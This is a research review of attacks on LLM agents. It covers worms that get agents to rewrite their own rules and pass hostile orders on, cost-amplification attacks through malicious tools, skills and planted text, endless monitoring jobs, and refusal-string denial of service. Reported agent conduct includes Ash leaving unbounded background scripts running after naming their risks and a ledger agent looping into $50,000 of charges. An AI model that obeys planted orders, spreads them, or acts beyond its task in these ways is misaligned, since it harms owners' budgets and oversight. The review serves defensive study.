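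The attack started with an order placed directly in one agent's prompt. The experiments therefore show what can happen once an agent has accepted the order, but they don't measure how often an outsider could get an agent to accept one by email.

### Orders that agents write into their own files

An order lasts longer if the agent copies it into a file that the program later reloads. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unmodified OpenClaw agents on a closed testbed. An infected agent persuaded a second agent to add text to its own operating rules. The text made the second agent run a harmful task at the start of each session and send the same text to other agents.

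The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. They counted a trial as successful only if the text entered the rules, the task ran after a restart and the agent then passed the text on. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those that used direct messages. One of the harmful tasks used up processing power, memory and tokens. It succeeded in 96 percent of direct-message trials with MiniMax M2.5, 76 percent with DeepSeek V3.2 and 38 to 44 percent with the other three models, which included Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash and Flux.

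Repeated attempts helped the attackers. An infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns. With Kimi K2.5, 22 percent of first attempts succeeded, and 40 percent of trials eventually did. If the attempts had been independent, about 53 percent of trials would have succeeded, so some targets refused consistently, but others gave in after first refusing.

In a separate set of 90 trials, the text was still in the agent's rules after five restarts every time. In *Breaking Agents*, by contrast, an old order in the conversation history had no effect. The results probably differ because the program presents the rules file to the model as instructions, not as a record of past events.

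Rewording limited the spread when agents passed the text along by direct message, because each model changed it a little and it lost some of its authority. These chains of infection reached an average of three agents out of a possible five. Chains that spread through links to a fixed web page averaged 4.1 agents, and those that spread through malicious add-ons that agents installed from a marketplace averaged 4.8.

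Zhang, Wei and colleagues also projected how the attack might spread among 40,000 agents. Even if owners cleaned half the infected agents in each round, 37 to 58 percent would remain infected, depending on the model. An agent with altered rules keeps infecting others until someone repairs it, whereas each message in the previous section's reply model gets its replies only once. The projection assumes that every agent meets five others per round and that all agents are equally easy to reach. The testbed also had no people to notice a strange request and little other traffic to distract the agents, so real outbreaks would probably spread more slowly.

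Zhang, Wei and colleagues simulated the channels and did not test email separately. But they cite an earlier worm, Morris II, that spread between simplified email assistants by getting them to forward a malicious message. It did not take lasting control of the assistants.

An order can also return through scheduled runs. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes attacks in which an agent saves hostile text to a file that it reads during a heartbeat or similar task. At the next run, the agent reads the text and may post it to a shared channel, where other agents pick it up. One saved order could therefore take effect at every heartbeat, even if each run were short. Zha and Wang report spread across three agent frameworks without any human action after the initial message, but they withhold the frameworks' names and detailed rates while the developers fix the problem.

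### Stopping the spread

With four of the models, the strongest written warnings reduced AgentWorm's overall success rate only from 65 to 37 percent. Blocking shell commands stopped all three harmful tasks, but agents still altered their rules and passed the text on at nearly the usual rate. An infected agent could therefore appear healthy while spreading the attack, and a version that ordered repeated messages instead of shell commands would still work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, makes the more general point that blocking one route isn't enough if another can produce the same effect.

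The attack never succeeded when the agent's tools ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files disappear after the session, because the altered rules never reached the agent's permanent files. But the agent also loses any useful changes it makes to those files. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations that Zhang, Wei and colleagues found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on. Many were templates, and public files may not represent private installations, but none of the 14 from active deployments used it either.

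## Tasks that never end

An agent can keep working indefinitely if nobody gives its task an end condition, or if that condition is never met. This can happen even when the agent has no messages to answer and no instruction to repeat itself. An end condition determines when the task is over, such as when a summary is finished or a set time arrives.

A task can fail to end in two ways. The run itself may continue because the model finds something more to do after every tool result, or the run may finish normally but leave a process running, such as a background script or a scheduled job. A run that continues uses tokens at every step, and a cap on steps would end it. A leftover process is harder to notice because the agent has already replied and appears idle. A script that never calls the model uses no tokens, only processor time and perhaps disk space, while a scheduled job that calls the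 model uses tokens every time it fires.

### Ordinary requests that invite them

The instruction "keep checking this page" has no end. "Tell me when the parcel arrives" ends only if the parcel arrives, and "try again until it works" ends only if it can work. People can give each other such instructions without trouble because a colleague who has spent a month looking out for a parcel will ask whether it still matters. A script can't ask, and an agent might not, so either could keep checking indefinitely.

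If an agent sets up a job that checks for the parcel every five minutes, the job runs 288 times a day. At 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, OpenClaw's estimate for a heartbeat in a fresh session, it uses 576,000 to 1.44 million tokens a day. That costs between $2.88 and $7.20 at the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier. An owner might overlook this for weeks, but over a year it adds up to between about $1,050 and $2,630.

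Retrying makes sense when a fault is temporary, such as an overloaded server, and is pointless when it is permanent, such as a damaged file. An agent often can't tell at first which kind it faces, but each failure is evidence. As an illustration, suppose that 90 percent of faults are temporary and that each retry then succeeds half the time. After k failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

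0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^k).

Suppose that one task in ten is impossible and that each attempt at any other task has a 50 percent chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the task is impossible is 78 percent. After ten, it is 99 percent, and the next retry has only about a 0.4 percent chance of success. A limit of ten retries would therefore abandon very few tasks that could have succeeded, while an agent that retried until it succeeded would never finish one task in ten.

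### Ash's two monitoring tasks

*Agents of Chaos* describes four attempts to create a loop, the first two of which were monitoring requests. In the first, a non-owner asked the agent Ash to look for recently modified files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, its own heartbeat checklist, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at increasingly long intervals for about three minutes and then declared the files stable.

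This request had an end condition, but Ash had to decide how long the files must stay unchanged to meet it. The run ended because Ash accepted a rough answer. If the scheduled job updated the checklist regularly, the files were never stable for long, and an agent that applied a stricter test might have kept checking indefinitely.

In the second attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into the checklist and then watch that file for staleness, so every check would change the file being checked. Ash wrote two shell scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it. It started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" without getting caught in a long run itself.

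Handing the job to scripts was partly sensible, because a script needs far less computation than a language model to compare two timestamps. Someone who asks for monitoring may also want it to continue, but a careful administrator would have set an expiry date or asked how long it should last. Ash may have used shell scripts because its cron jobs did not work in the first days of the experiment. If so, the monitoring was a little less persistent as a result, because restarting the machine normally ends a background script, whereas cron jobs continue afterward.

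During the relay, Flux set up a cron job to check for messages from Ash. It had no end date, so it could have kept running after the conversation ended. If the later account of the relay is right, the agents probably stopped the job themselves.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents readily turn short requests into permanent changes on the owner's server. Two cases are weak evidence for "readily", especially since the researchers designed the second request to cause a loop. They also write that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, which is hard to reconcile with the first attempt, where Ash checked for three minutes and stopped.

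### Listing the dangers without stopping the scripts

After the second attempt, the user asked Ash what would happen if they requested the same thing for ten files. Ash correctly answered that this would waste resources, cause conflicts over logs and files, and leave processes that would be hard to manage or kill later. But it left its two scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

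Ash may have left the scripts running because nobody asked it to stop them. The question was hypothetical, and a list of problems was a good answer. Stopping a script takes a tool call, whereas Ash could finish its run by returning text. As far as Ash could tell from the conversation, the user wanted the monitoring, so ending it without being asked might have been a mistake.

Shapira and colleagues explain their agents' failures more broadly by placing the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at this level can carry out parts of a task by itself but can't reliably recognize when it should hand over to its owner. This would explain why Ash could assess endless monitoring in general but didn't apply the assessment to what it had just done. Ash had also diagnosed Flux's confusion about a twin and done nothing about it.

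An experimenter could test the simpler explanation by asking an agent directly whether its own scripts should still be running. If the agent then stopped them, the wording of the question would explain much of the failure. Until someone runs that test, owners shouldn't assume that an agent that can describe a risk will act on it.

### A catalogue of overruns

Problem reports that users of open-source software send to its developers on GitHub provide evidence that such faults also occur outside the laboratory. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an agent system overran its budget or ran up unexpected costs. These cases come from 21 sub-projects in 18 ecosystems, or families of related software. Another 47 entries, which mostly document missing safeguards, comprise 28 gaps that developers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five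 borderline cases.

Khan sorts all 110 entries by mechanism. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks. Problems with tracking costs account for 22 entries, and growing context and growing storage account for 13 each. In 12 entries the framework had no spending limit, and 11 involve agents that delegate work to several others at once.

The counts for each mechanism are rough. When two people independently sorted the entries by mechanism, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a developer's comment. Even so, Khan warns that the figure of 63 depends on how one separates faults from feature requests.

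A single user reported the largest documented loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the catalogue's monetary total. A retry loop that spent five cents every ten seconds would reach that sum in five days.

Khan stresses that the catalogue does not estimate how common overruns are. Khan selected projects partly because their users had reported runaway spending, then searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The sample also excludes closed commercial products and unreported overruns. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without those keywords and found possible cases in 12, which makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few frameworks. But only one person classified these cases, many on partial evidence. The result is also a share of projects with at least one report, so it does not show what share of agents overspend.

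Khan uses the catalogue to argue for a budget type in the programming language Rust. Such a budget would limit how much a loop can spend, but the task would still be unfinished when the money ran out.

### Two accidents without an attacker

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes a far more expensive case. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software services in under an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted active business transactions.

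Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the Mandiant report. A financial-services company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record. Churchill says the agent could disrupt transactions because it could write to the billing databases as well as read them. Churchill runs a business that uses agents and is retelling another company's case, so these details are less certain than the totals.

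The totals work out to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second, so the agent was spending about $830 a minute. At $5 per million tokens, $3.33 would pay for about 667,000 input tokens, so the calls were either very large or went to something more expensive than an ordinary language model. Given how often the agent made them, many probably ran at the same time. If an alert had taken ten minutes to reach someone who could stop the agent, the delay would have cost about $8,300.

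*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a second, slower accident, in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, just under $500. He had lost his Codex chats to a software glitch and asked the agent to revive an ambitious project. It began reviewing the same data over and over on a computer that he accessed remotely. He was travelling in Europe with a poor connection and didn't check on it.

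OpenAI charged him through automatic top-ups of $5, on some days more than 20 times, and he had set no limit on them. Prepaid credit limits spending if the agent stops when the credit runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that limit. The loss came from about 100 charges, each small enough to look like normal use.

Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible account of a failure without access to its cause.

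### Why models repeat themselves

Language models can also get stuck within a single response. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same short passage appeared at least 20 times.

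Loops were most common at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while the larger model whose responses it learned from looped in 4 percent. If it had learned perfectly, it would loop no more often than the larger model, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

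They demonstrate one such error with a small model trained to find its way through a graph. At a junction, the training examples took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learns to go back, but if it hasn't learned which of n branches is correct, it gives each a probability of 0.7/n. With three branches, that is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3. A model that always takes the most likely action therefore goes back to the start, even though the examples usually went forward, and does the same when it returns to the junction. In the experiment, which had five branches, the model reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

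A model can also make the same wrong choice each time it returns to a decision. In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction and restarted the problem several times, making the same mistake each time. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because a model becomes more confident in continuing a passage the more often it has repeated it. Raising the temperature breaks up most loops but doesn't correct the learning errors. In a version of the graph task that included some exploration, the model's responses at temperature 1 were still about 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

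*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines how loops begin and why they last. Its test has 700 problems chosen to provoke repetition, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on just under 5 percent of them with its reasoning mode on, while a small open model looped on 62 percent. Loops of repeated sentences tended to start when the model couldn't solve the problem but didn't give up, and instead began sentence after sentence with "But" or "Wait". Its ideas started to repeat before its wording did. The model then relied heavily on the most recent text, which was already repetitive, and so produced more of the same.

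Pipis and colleagues found less looping in the larger models of a family, but Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping. The studies used different problems and settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Neither study tested agents, but an agent that keeps retrying may repeat itself for similar reasons. When a tool returns the same error, the model faces nearly the same decision again, with a record of having just tried the same action. But a tool result can also contain new information that breaks the pattern, and an agent can continue past the maximum length of a single response by taking another step. Without detailed logs, nobody can tell whether these mechanisms caused the accounting loop or the Codex loop. They aren't needed to explain Ash's scripts, because an endless loop in a script keeps running without the model repeating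 anything.

### Which of these a stranger could start

Albergotti started the Codex loop himself, and nothing in his account suggests that an outside message contributed. To cause the same loop, a stranger would have needed to get text into something the agent read.

The accounting loop began with bad data, and there is no sign that an outsider supplied it. But an agent that processes emailed invoices reads files made by strangers. A damaged attachment, sent deliberately or by accident, could make a tool fail and start a similar loop. Some of the retry loops in Khan's catalogue could also start this way, if the failing tool depends on a file or website that a stranger controls. A message can start work on an agent that has no spending limit, although it can't remove a limit the owner has set.

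A non-owner started both Ash's scripts and Flux's cron job through requests on Discord. Similar requests could arrive by email. A correspondent might ask an agent to let them know when a document is ready, and the agent might set up a job to check for it. If the owner then abandoned the document, the job would keep running. Such a message contains no hidden instruction for a prompt-injection filter to detect, and the correspondent may not intend any harm.

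## Messages that make ordinary work expensive

A message can also cause cost amplification, in which the agent completes its task correctly but uses far more tokens, time or money than needed. The owner sees a good answer and has no obvious reason to check the log.

An amplification factor is the amount of a resource used under attack divided by a baseline. An attacker can raise it by making the agent carry more text from step to step, write or reason at greater length, or take more steps. These effects compound, because at each extra step the model rereads the retained text and may produce another long output.

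Suppose an ordinary run has four model calls, each with 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The table uses assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens, as earlier, and $25 per million output tokens. It leaves out the normal growth of the history.

| Run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 1,200 | $0.23 |
| With a 20,000-token email in every call | 120,000 | 1,200 | $0.63 |
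| With ten times the output per call | 40,000 | 12,000 | $0.50 |
| With three times as many calls | 120,000 | 3,600 | $0.69 |
| With all three changes | 360,000 | 36,000 | $2.70 |

Each change alone multiplies the cost by between two and three. Together they multiply it by almost 12.

### A hard problem in the middle of an easy task

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack closest to an ordinary email. A short text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, gets the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. That page contains a demanding problem and an instruction to keep reasoning thoroughly. The agent works on the problem and then returns to its original task, but the instruction stays in its history and lengthens its reasoning at later steps.

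Li and colleagues split the attack because long text often doesn't get through the first stage intact. Agents shorten or summarize what they read, so a short trigger is more likely to get through than a long problem hidden in a cluttered page.

The researchers tested shopping, email and operating-system agents with and without the attack. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attacked email agent took 335 seconds per task instead of 30 and produced 9.9 times as many reasoning tokens. Its accuracy was 96 percent with the attack and 95 percent without it. The time per task rose from 28 to 320 seconds with GPT-OSS-120B and from 17 to 182 seconds with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A correspondent might not notice a five-minute delay, but at that rate an agent that handles one email at a time would get through about 11 emails an hour instead of 120.

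These figures describe what happens once the agent has opened the attacker's page. When the researchers had full access to the model's internals, text in the content that the email agent read triggered the visit in 93 to 94 percent of cases. When they could only query the model from outside, the rate was 49 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 52 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, both old models. Even when the agent opened the page, the problem on it didn't always take effect. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates to get a rough overall rate, which is 86 percent for Llama and 42 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

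The attack requires full access to the model, which anyone can get by downloading a model with open weights and running it on their own hardware. An owner who uses such a model is therefore more exposed to this attack than one who uses a closed model, provided the attacker knows or guesses which model it is.

Preparing the attack also costs money. For the shopping agent on GPT-3.5-Turbo, finding a working trigger took 4,310 model calls and cost $9.75. Finding an effective problem took another 900 test runs and about 19.6 million tokens, which would have cost at least $9.80 at the prices in the study. An average test run used 21,000 tokens and cost at most about three cents. The finished attack would produce longer runs than the average test, but the attacker would probably still have to affect several hundred runs before the owners' bills exceeded the preparation costs. The attack is therefore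 a poor way to hurt one owner financially, but it makes more sense for someone who wants to slow agents down or can reuse the same text against many agents.

### Tools that demand extra work

An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can respond to every call to that tool, rather than only planting text once. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tool servers, the programs that provide tools to an agent. The modified server's responses requested a long piece of filler with each call. If the agent abbreviated the filler, the server returned a request to try again. After the agent had completed several such calls, the server returned the same result as the original server.

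The paper tests six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, on 464 queries that each need a single tool. The factor of up to 658 in its abstract comes from Mistral Large on one of two benchmarks, where the attack raised average output from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query. Seed-32B had the longest average output, at 90,298 tokens, but this was only about 95 times the 950 tokens it wrote without the attack. At $25 per million output tokens, the average attacked query would cost $1.43 for Mistral Large and $2.26 for Seed-32B.

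A large relative increase in electricity use can also cost little. In one test with Llama, energy use rose 561-fold, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the larger amount costs 95 cents.

The agents usually still solved the task. The share of queries that both triggered the long exchange and ended correctly was about 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal success rate, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of that gap may come from queries that didn't trigger the long exchange, so it doesn't measure how many tasks failed because of the attack. Zhou and colleagues ran all the tests in a simulator with prepared tool results, and they acknowledge that deployed agents may behave differently.

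In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) registered 14 malicious tools on three servers alongside normal ones. The malicious tools drew agents into cycles of calls, which increased token use by up to 142.4 times. The attack could also worsen the task's results, so some of these runs may fall outside the definition of cost amplification. Controls meant to keep the models concise did not reliably prevent the loops.

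Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the test most relevant to OpenClaw. In *Clawdrain*, they put a similar demand for filler and repeated calls into a malicious skill, which they ran in a real OpenClaw installation from April 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier version of the study reported factors of about 6 to 7, which other papers still cite. In the revised version, median cumulative input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of ordinary requests to the same model.

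These factors are much lower than those from the simulator, but the attack isn't necessarily weaker in proportion. An OpenClaw agent reads thousands of tokens of instructions and workspace files even for a trivial request, so the baseline is high. Dong and colleagues also measured input, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured output. An agent with a command line can also write a script to generate the filler, as some did in the OpenClaw test, which reduced their output. Others used many tokens on trial and error while trying to satisfy the skill, so a capable agent's attempt to save work could instead increase its token use.

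Whether an owner would notice depends on the interface. A graphical chat window may show each tool call, while a terminal may show only a short progress message. An agent that runs on a schedule may show nothing until the bill arrives. Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled runs to protect their budget, so their factors don't include the cost of an agent that repeatedly uses the malicious skill on its own.

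### A factor of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

*Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the largest relative increase in cost. The attacker in their test controls only the content of the results returned by a tool the agent already uses. Each result contains extra text and a plausible reason for the agent to continue, such as a list of partial matches with more on the next page. The agent program adds each result to the history, so the owner pays for it again at every later model call.

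Zhang and colleagues built six versions of the attack. Four mainly enlarge the input that the agent retains. The direct version returns the same amount of padding each time, a second varies the padding's format and size, a third starts small and grows, and a fourth adjusts the size to stay below a suspected limit. The fifth asks for verbose answers, which increases the output, and the sixth sends the agent from tool to tool, which increases the number of steps.

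They ran 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. For each session, they added up the input tokens over all N calls and divided by the input of the first call:

factor = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁.

The highest factor, 14,293, came from Mistral Large under the direct attack. Each factor is relative to a single call at the start of the same session, not to a harmless session doing the same work, so a session of 40 calls would have a factor of 40 even if the context never grew. Harmless sessions had median factors of about 24 to 55 in five of the six model families, and one reached 208.7. In the remaining family, they had a factor of 1.

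The factor, a session's total input tokens divided by those in its first call, depends heavily on the size of that call. Suppose a session has 40 calls and every tool result adds 1,000 tokens. If the first call contains 50 tokens, the cost formula from the opening section gives a total of 782,000 input tokens and a factor of 15,640. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens, as it might in OpenClaw, the total is 1.18 million and the factor is 118. At $5 per million tokens, the second session costs $5.90 and the first costs $3.91, although the second session's factor is more than 130 times smaller.

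The costs in the study were modest. Of 256 sessions, including 13 additional ones, 78 had a positive list price: 69 attacks and nine harmless sessions. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. Attacks averaged 82 cents and harmless sessions 1.4 cents, a difference of about 59 times. That is a serious increase, but the comparison rests on only nine harmless sessions, and a $3.40 bill is a problem mainly if the attacker can cause it many times.

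The attack also didn't always work. With Llama, the direct attack had a median factor of 39.8, slightly below the 42.3 for harmless sessions, because every attacked session ended within two turns. The version that started small reached a median of 113.2. With GPT-4o-mini, the direct attack had a median of 106.7, about three times the harmless figure.

Much of the difference in cost depends on how long the agent keeps going. In a separate test, harmless and malicious sessions all had exactly four turns and four tool calls, and the malicious ones cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. The same malicious sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as the first prompt alone, so they can look almost harmless or very expensive depending on the baseline.

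Keeping the full history raised costs by 21.2 to 35.9 percent, as described in the opening section, but the median increase was only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the tasks were short and the models were cheap. The percentage can be used to estimate the effect on a larger bill, but it doesn't account for the factor of 14,293, which also reflects the number of calls and the tiny first input.

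### Why the factors can't be ranked

The following table shows what four of the studies measured and what they compared it with.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What increased | Baseline | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, email agent | Text the agent reads and a web page | Reasoning tokens | Same agent without the attack | 5.3 to 9.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens | Same model with the original server | 65.5 to 658 |
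| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Median cumulative input tokens | Ordinary requests to the same model | 2.74 to 16.40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from a tool | Cumulative input tokens | First call of the same session | Up to 14,293 |

These increases aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the last attack is more than a thousand times as strong as the first. A tenfold increase in reasoning tokens could cost more than a several-hundredfold increase in some other quantity if the original task already needed a lot of reasoning. The models and tasks also differ, and some studies give averages or medians while others highlight a maximum.

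An owner learns more from the extra cost per message and the number of such messages a sender can get processed than from the factor by which an attack multiplies the cost. An attack that raises the cost of a reply from one cent to $1 has a factor of 100 and adds 99 cents per message. Another that raises it from 50 cents to $5 has a factor of only 10 but adds $4.50. To make their results comparable, researchers would have to report the total input and output, the price, the number of steps and the time for the same task with and without the attack.

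### What a sender can achieve without controlling a tool

Someone who can only send messages to an agent usually can't change its tools or install a skill. Dong and colleagues list prompt injection as one possible way to get an agent to create and install a malicious skill, but in their tests they installed it themselves. Their factors therefore don't measure how often an email could get a skill installed. This route wouldn't work against an agent without permission to install skills.

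When an agent opens its mailbox with a tool, a stranger who sent it an email controls part of the tool's result and can enlarge the retained input by writing a long message. If an email of 20,000 tokens stays in the history for ten later calls, the agent processes another 200,000 tokens. These cost $1 at the assumed price, or about ten cents if caching reduces the price of repeated input by 90 percent. The sender doesn't have to persuade the model to do anything, but the program can prevent the cost by shortening the message before the model reads it.

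After the first message, an email sender has less control over the agent than a malicious tool server does. The server can answer each call with another demand and withhold the result the agent needs, while the sender has to write another email. A link to a website would give the sender some of that control, because the site could return new material each time the agent visited. The OTora attack uses only a limited form of this, and it would fail against an email agent that couldn't open web pages.

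Text alone can also increase the number of steps, as the planted text in *LoopTrap* did. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text in documents and other material to increase guardrails' token use 13 to 63 times. Guardrails are models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Owners who pay for the guardrail would also pay for the extra tokens.

A sender may be able to run up the owner's bill without an attack. For example, an agent that helps strangers can receive a clear request to compare a dozen long documents and explain every difference. The work is useful to the sender and the agent may do it efficiently, so a detector that looks for waste would find none, but the owner still pays for it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash's monitoring scripts also began with an ordinary-looking request.

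A single message would probably cause a slow reply and cost between a few cents and a few dollars, not thousands of times the usual amount. This estimate is based on laboratory tests and assumed prices. An expensive model, a very long context or an agent that starts many tasks at once could push the cost higher. A sender can also repeat the message, and these attacks work whether or not the owner is watching.

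### Correct answers and spending caps

Li and colleagues argue that their attack is hard to stop because the agent keeps behaving correctly. Many safeguards end a run when the agent takes an invalid action, abandons its goal or breaks a policy, so an attack that causes one of these failures may end early. These safeguards do not trigger if the agent spends five minutes on a hard problem and then answers the email properly.

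The argument is convincing for safeguards that judge what an agent does. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues had two safety models examine complete records of their attack, the models flagged less than 3 percent of cases, probably because the records contained no dangerous content. A model asked to monitor its own behavior did no better.

But the argument doesn't apply to a plain token budget. A program can stop an agent after 50,000 tokens whether or not the agent has used them well. Li and colleagues list budget limits among early-stop safeguards, which they say mainly respond to visible deviations in behavior, but a budget responds only to the amount used. Elsewhere they make the narrower objection that a tight budget will cut off difficult but legitimate tasks, while a loose one leaves room for a slow attack.

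In the priced sessions from *Persistent Billable State*, 51 of the 69 attacks cost more than ten cents, while none of the nine harmless sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. A ten-cent cap would have cut those 51 attacks short, though the last call could have exceeded it, and would not have affected the harmless sessions. The other 18 attacks would not have triggered it. Longer legitimate tasks are harder to distinguish from attacks, and in another test by Zhang and colleagues the same cap stopped nine of 24 such tasks before they were complete.

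Zhou and colleagues tested caps on tokens and tool calls. The caps limited the maximum cost, but with most models the attack still succeeded under tight caps by using as much of the allowance as it could. An owner who permits three times the normal cost per run should therefore expect some attacks to cost almost that much. If a sender got 100 messages processed at 2.9 times the normal cost, the owner would pay for the equivalent of 290 normal runs, even though no run reached the cap. Only a limit that covers several runs together would stop this.

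Li and colleagues count it as a success for the defense when a cap stops the agent early, since their attacker wants the agent to keep working and finish correctly. An owner who was waiting for the answer might disagree, because the stranger's message has still kept the agent from doing its job.

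## How an agent stops answering

An agent is unresponsive to a correspondent when it doesn't give a timely, useful answer to a message that would normally get one. The sender sees either silence or a brief message saying the agent won't help. The agent may be busy, its storage may be full, or the conversation may be too long for the context window. The model or a filter may be refusing, or someone may have persuaded the agent to withdraw. Silence can also be correct, because some agents ignore certain messages on purpose.

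An agent can be too busy to keep up with its messages even if every run succeeds. Suppose a message arrives every four minutes and takes five minutes to handle, slightly less time than the email agent needed under the OTora attack. After eight hours, 120 messages have arrived and the agent has answered 96, so the next sender has to wait about two hours. The agents that CORBA blocked were instead busy repeating an order.

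### Telling the causes apart

The owner can look at logs that the sender can't see.

| Cause | What the owner would probably find |
|---|---|
| Busy | A run in progress and messages waiting behind it |
| Full storage | Rejected mail or failed attempts to write files, while chat may still work |
| Full context | A reply that breaks off, or a recent summary of the history |
| Refusal | Repeated refusals in one conversation, while a new one works |
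| Withdrawal | Normal runs that end with the agent declining to help, or a change to its own settings |

Some model providers also report why a response ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, each response from Claude carries a stop reason that shows whether Claude refused, filled its context window or reached the reply's length limit. Exceeding a rate limit produces an error instead. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that a refusal counts as a successful response, so an owner who monitors only errors will miss it. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, a refused turn can carry the same stop reason as a completed one. Claude also sometimes returns an empty response marked as complete, particularly after a tool result.

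An owner without good logs can write to the agent in a new conversation and through a different channel. If the agent answers in the new conversation, the old conversation's history or queue is the likely problem. If chat works and email doesn't, the owner should check the mailbox first.

### Ten large emails

Shapira and colleagues tested how Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, handled storage. A non-owner asked each agent to remember all its conversations with her. The agents kept a file on her that grew with every exchange, and they didn't tell the owner about the storage burden. She then sent a series of emails, each with a file of about 10 megabytes. After about ten emails, the owner confirmed that the mail server was out of service.

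The memory file probably had little to do with the agent no longer answering. If each exchange added 2 kilobytes of text, filling the agent's 20-gigabyte disk would take ten million exchanges. The attachments added up much faster, but ten of them total only about 100 megabytes, or half a percent of the disk, so filling it would take about 2,000 emails.

The agents used ProtonMail accounts, and ten emails can't have overwhelmed ProtonMail's servers, so some smaller limit must have applied. The study doesn't identify it. The mailbox may have reached its quota, ProtonMail may have temporarily restricted the account, or the program that fetched the agent's mail may have failed on the large files. An owner would have to delete mail in the first case, wait in the second and restart the program in the third.

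The study also doesn't report whether both mailboxes failed, how long the outage lasted or whether the agents still answered on Discord. The non-owner was working by email, so she stopped there. She could have asked the agent to delete the attachments and then continued, but she didn't test this. The experiment shows that a stranger could disable email in this setup with very little effort, but other owners can't use it to estimate how many messages their own agents could withstand.

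A full context window usually causes only a partial failure. OpenClaw summarizes older messages before the window fills, and if a response reaches the limit, the sender may still get part of an answer. The summary can cause problems if it omits something important.

### Refusals that persist

One message can cause repeated refusals because the agent program resends the conversation history with every call. If a provider's filter rejects a passage in one call, it will probably reject the next call too. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the conversation, and warns that refusals will otherwise continue. Summarizing the history may not help, because a model would have to read the same passage to do so.

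Outsiders could once easily cause such refusals. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their programs handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who got this string into a document, tool result or shared chat could stop an agent from answering until someone cleaned its history. In a group chat, one member could make the agent stop answering for everyone. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behavior by May 2026.

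*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes how, before the patch, someone put the string on the talk page of an agent that edited Wikipedia. Every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error. The log showed policy violations, so the agent's operator first removed its Wikipedia task. The runs kept failing, probably because earlier ones had left the string in the stored context. Finding the cause took 12 hours. The operator then cleared the old context and had the program replace the string before it reached the model. The agent wrote this account itself, but The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* also reports that the string stopped the agent.

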